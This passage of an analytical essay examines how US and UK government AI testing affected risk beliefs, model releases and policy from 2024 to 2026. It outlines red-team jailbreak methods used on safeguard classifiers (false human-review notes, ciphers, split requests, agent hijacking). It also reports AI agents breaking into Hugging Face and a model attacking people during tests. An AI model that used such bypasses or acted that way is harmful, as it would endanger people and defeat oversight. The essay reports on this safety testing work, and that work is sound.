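Anthropic saw the institutes' initial findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the model below its own threshold for special protections, and released it. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for regulation, thought the same findings should have caused alarm. It argued that if human biologists offered terrorists free help designing a virus, the country would have a national security crisis. In other industries, it added, a product that failed its safety tests would be recalled. It saw the testers' shortage of time and money as a further reason for worry, and asked what companies less careful than Anthropic might be releasing. It wanted Congress to give US AISI a formal legal basis.

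The Center's article goes too far in places. The Center credited Sonnet with matching or beating experts at "interpreting and manipulating" DNA and protein sequences, but Sonnet scored well below the experts on cloning, the questions closest to manipulating DNA. The article covered only biology and safeguards, leaving out the hacking test on which Sonnet did slightly worse than a model already on the market. But the Center was right that a short test leaves room for doubt, and the biology experts in the 2025 study would agree that weak safeguards become very dangerous once a model has the skill.

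Neither response shows that anyone changed their mind. Anthropic had a product to sell, the Center had a cause to promote, and neither published an estimate from before the tests. They also disagree largely about what should follow from the results. Anthropic asked whether the model had crossed the company's own threshold, while the Center asked whether anyone should sell products whose safeguards break so easily.

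The report on o1 left less to disagree about, mainly because it did not cover safeguards. Optimists can point to o1's scores, which were mostly no better than Sonnet's, and worried observers can point to its gain in cryptography. But the report gives readers who think broken safeguards are the main danger no new evidence.

### Do readers bend mixed evidence to fit their views?

The best-known reason to expect people to interpret the same evidence in opposite ways is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's opinion and find fault with the rest. In Lord, Ross and Lepper's death-penalty experiment, supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both groups became more confident in their views.

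The Sonnet report is mixed in much the same way. Going by the experiment, the worried observer would dismiss the low capability scores because the testers had too little time, accept the jailbreak results, and end with a risk estimate above 50%. The optimist would trust the scores, call the jailbreaks unrealistic, and end below 5%.

Lord, Ross and Lepper measured change by asking participants how their views had moved, which is less reliable than comparing answers given before and after. Later studies mostly found that people were less stubborn. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three survey experiments and found no sign that evidence against people's opinions strengthened those opinions. Even believers in conspiracy theories became substantially less convinced after an AI chatbot gave them evidence tailored to their own claims, according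 to the research that *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on.

If people respond to the joint reports in this way, both observers should move in the same direction and stay far apart. Suppose they both think a dangerous model is two-thirds as likely as a harmless one to produce the results in the report. The worried observer's estimate that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 40%, and the optimist's falls from 5% to 3.4%. Someone who looked only at the remaining gap might wrongly conclude that neither had changed their estimate.

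The forecasting evidence fits this second prediction better. After the laboratory trial, nearly three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, and the range of opinion narrowed. But the trial's results pointed mostly one way, and forecasters in such surveys are used to revising their numbers. Nobody has shown that campaigners, company staff or ordinary readers would do the same with a report that is half reassuring and half alarming. Rational readers' estimates could also diverge if they disagree about which half matters more.

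The conspiracy studies suggest another reason why a government report might change few people's minds. The chatbot responded to each person's own reasons for believing, while the joint reports gave everyone the same scores. A worried observer who mainly doubts that the testers could have found a danger learns little from being told again that they found none.

Testers could find out which prediction is right with little extra work. Before releasing a report, they could show readers the test's design without its results, ask how likely the test is to catch a dangerous model, and record the readers' risk estimates. They could then reveal the results and ask both questions again. Biased readers would rate the same test lower after seeing results that contradicted their views. Active Site did something similar when it had forecasters say in advance how different outcomes of its trial would change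 their estimates, which makes it harder for them to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards.

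## What the results changed in releases and policy

The decisions companies and governments made after each round of tests give some evidence of what they believed, but they reveal the effect of alarming results much better than the effect of clean ones. Suppose a company would hold back a model only if it put the chance of danger above 20%. If a clean test lowers its estimate from 10% to 1%, the company releases the model, as it would have done anyway, and outsiders see no effect. If an alarming test raises the estimate from 10% to 30%, the company holds the model back, and outsiders can see the effect.

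### Releases in 2024

Both models were already on sale when the institutes published their reports, so readers could not have used the reports to argue for or against release. Anthropic and OpenAI received initial findings in private and could have used those.

Under Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's scorecard, a test that finds no dangerous capability allows the company to release a model with fewer safeguards, so negative results do lead developers to take fewer precautions. But both companies also ran their own tests, and neither has shown that its decision would have been different without the government's.

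A year later a government did cite a reassuring finding. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced UK AISI's report on AI trends. It said that the institute had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in controlled experiments, and that no model had behaved harmfully or spontaneously in its tests. Ministers used the finding to reassure the public but did not cut back on testing, and the Treasury promised the institute more money the following October. Claude Mythos 5 undermined the reassurance seven months after the announcement, when it attacked real people during one of the institute's own tests.

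The American government loosened its approach to AI soon after the joint reports. In January 2025, a month after the o1 report, Trump issued an executive order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He had just taken office with his own priorities, so the timing alone is very weak evidence that modest test scores influenced the order.

### Flaws that the companies fixed

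Testing has had its clearest effect on safeguards. In September 2025 both companies described flaws that government testers had found in products newer than the two 2024 models.

One of these products was ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the American centre found two weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user was logged in. The testers first thought that nobody could exploit the weaknesses, and if they had stopped there, they would have recorded a negative result. They then combined the weaknesses with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

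UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without some guardrails, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring system, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its product, the way it enforced its rules, and the training of its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

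Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect Claude. Testers got past an early version with a note falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request. Others hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak led the company to redesign the system, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

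These are the companies' own accounts, and neither gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the fixes. But they are specific, and they explain why safeguard tests change developers' behaviour more easily than capability tests do. A developer can fix a flaw in its safeguards, but it has no obvious response to learning that its model solved 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks.

The safeguard fixes can also lower a risk estimate more than a test that finds no dangerous capability. If they cut the chance that safeguards fail from 90% to 45%, the estimated risk of misuse halves for both the optimist and the worried observer. If a test detects a dangerous capability only half the time when a model has it, finding none lowers the worried observer's estimate by less than a third.

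### Washington after Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated network attack at UK AISI. By late May the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, explain how it is meant to work:

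1. Agencies build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.
4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government, before everyone else.

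Trump's order ruled out a compulsory licence. Levi and colleagues still expect some pressure to take part, because companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The White House was keeping the finished framework secret as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

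Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials drew up the order after concern about the hacking risks of Anthropic's models. That fits the idea that alarming evidence leads an otherwise sceptical government to act, but it doesn't show that the evidence came from government tests. Anthropic's own claims about its models were also public, and the American centre had published no report on Mythos.

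David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government would review only models that represented "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Under that rule, the government probably would not have reviewed the upgraded Sonnet or o1, since each was only slightly better than models already on sale. A developer that improves its models in many small steps might never trigger a review.

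The government acted much more forcefully ten days after the order. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to stop exporting Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic, which had launched the models three days earlier, said it could comply only by shutting them down entirely. According to the company, officials believed they knew a way around the safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable to find software flaws for attacks. Anthropic objected that the method had revealed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find.

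A similar finding had no comparable result in 2024, when both institutes easily got past Sonnet's safeguards and the model stayed on sale. The most likely explanation is that officials now thought the model behind the safeguards could do real damage. Anthropic objected, using the same logic as comparisons with reference models, that shutting this model down protected nobody if people could already find the same flaws with other public models. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government published no test, and the American centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

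### London's warnings

The British government's reactions are easier to trace to its testers. On 16 April it sent business leaders an open letter about AI and hacking, and its announcement cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos had substantially more offensive ability than any model the institute had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The test was not the only cause, since Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) also links the letter to an announcement that new models might find weak defences at unprecedented speed.

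The clearest case came on 1 December, after two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, published a companion post to the results telling organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks without human help. He also expected models that anyone can download to reach the same level during 2027.

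Haigh told organisations to take systems off the internet where possible, use passkeys, keep tested backups, and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said that only the urgency of this advice was new. The test therefore changed the official estimate of the danger more clearly than it changed the recommended precautions. The warning does not show whether businesses have followed the advice.

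### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November UK AISI's two directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, of a broader danger (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. This brought closer the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

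Inc. Russia gives a fuller account of the evidence. The directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. Among the figures were these:

- In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February.
- The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents doing the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

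The directors also argued that partial automation is dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes those systems miss can affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so some of the danger may arise before a test timed to the public launch. Even well-run pre-deployment tests are therefore less reassuring.

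The directors acknowledged that they did not know when or by how much progress would speed up, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow it. Much of their evidence came from the companies' own measurements, so the letter is better understood as an expert judgement informed by tests than as a test result. In one of the letter's strongest statements, the directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. An optimist could fairly point out that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would fail either, since those systems do not exist yet.

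Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. There he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI out of the hands of people who would misuse it. He also asked companies to be open with UK AISI and offered its help in evaluating their models.

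Nobody can give the letter sole credit, because several things had happened within days of each other. The cyber-attack on the work and pensions ministry had come the week before, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He had talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, he had also seen the Zero Energy findings before he spoke. In comments collected in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough of UnHerd credited the attack and the letter together. The £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence that Downing Street mentioned was already in the Budget.

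The institute's tests still played a part in his change of mind. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his comments to the institute's research on how quickly AI was improving at hacking. The institute had also spent three years publishing both dull and alarming results, which made its warnings more believable. That may be the most useful effect the negative results of 2024 had on policy, though nobody has measured it.

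### Incidents as a rival cause

Elsewhere, incidents seem to have influenced people more than test reports did. On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups asked the US Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons. In Britain, a letter on the UK Parliament website asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

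METR found that the Hugging Face attack began during one of OpenAI's own hacking evaluations, so tests can alarm people by going wrong as well as by producing a high score. A low score on hacking challenges can't easily reassure people who have just read about a break-in, and someone worried about what agents do without permission would reasonably give the break-in more weight.

### Why it matters who is reassured

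The effect of a test on cooperation depends on whose estimate it lowers and how far. Take a company or government, called the actor here, that is deciding whether to restrain itself, for example by delaying a release. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the danger is real, L what it would lose on average if so, c the cost of restraint, and f the fraction by which restraint cuts the danger. Without restraint, the expected loss is pL. With restraint, it is p(1 − f)L + c. Restraint is worth its cost when:

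p > c / (fL)

Suppose a delay costs the actor $1 billion, the danger would cost it $500 billion, and the delay cuts the danger by a tenth. The threshold is 1/(0.1 × 500), or 2%.

Suppose the optimist and the worried observer each run a company and see the same clean test, which the optimist trusts and the worried observer doubts. In the earlier example, the optimist's estimate fell from 5% to 0.55%, and the worried observer's fell from 50% to 48.6%. With a threshold of 2%, the optimist stops contributing and the worried observer continues. At this threshold, the optimist would stop for any test with a sensitivity above about 0.63, while the worried observer would need a sensitivity of about 0.98.

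If the model is harmless, the optimist has saved $1 billion and done nothing wrong. Problems arise if the test missed something, or if the optimist also drops precautions meant for the next model. The remaining actor then bears the whole cost and may get less benefit, since a delay by one company achieves little when its rival continues. If f falls from 10% to 1% once the optimist leaves, the worried observer's threshold rises from 2% to 20%. An observer whose estimate is 48.6% would still keep the precautions, but one who had trusted the test more and fallen to 9.5% would now drop them too.

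The formula fits some of what happened. Closing a security hole takes a day or so, so c is tiny and a company should do it whatever it thinks about AI catastrophe. The change to the American review period also fits. Sacks said that officials had cut it from 90 days to 30 and that companies could now take part without delaying releases. If the cost is proportional to the length of the review, this lowers the threshold by two-thirds, from 2% to about 0.7%, unless the shorter review also catches fewer problems. New evidence seems to have pushed Burnham over a threshold. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week, described AI as "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July.

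There is much less evidence that negative results make optimists stop contributing. Nobody has documented a company's or government's private estimates before and after a clean test. Forecasters who learned that AI had barely helped novices in the laboratory lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk by a third, not by a factor of nine. If people contribute only when their estimate is above 2%, a fall of a third would stop only those who started between 2% and 3%.

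In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Anthropic continued to build more capable models. This is consistent with the formula if its leaders believe that stopping alone would achieve little, or if their estimate is lower than Hubinger's. It also shows a weakness in the formula, which is that L counts only the actor's own losses, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A company that bore a tenth of the loss would have a threshold ten times as high as one that counted all of it. Anthropic does sometimes hold back. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on the day Burnham spoke, Amodei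 announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing the company's latest model so that it could strengthen its safety.

Trump's record fits least well. His administration responded to Mythos with the June order, but in September, after a summer of incidents, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Later that month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that he called "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent move in the opposite direction from June. If he believes that restraint would give China the lead, his c is so high that even very alarming results might not be enough. Unlike the actor in the formula, a government can also impose the cost on companies instead of bearing it.

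An international agreement would change f. A country that restrains itself alone may barely reduce the danger, but it could reduce it a great deal if its rivals did the same, which would lower the threshold for everyone. That is the best argument for Burnham's compact. But the leaders' summit is in November 2027, and at the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the best models would by then complete hacking tasks about six times as long. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit before acting.
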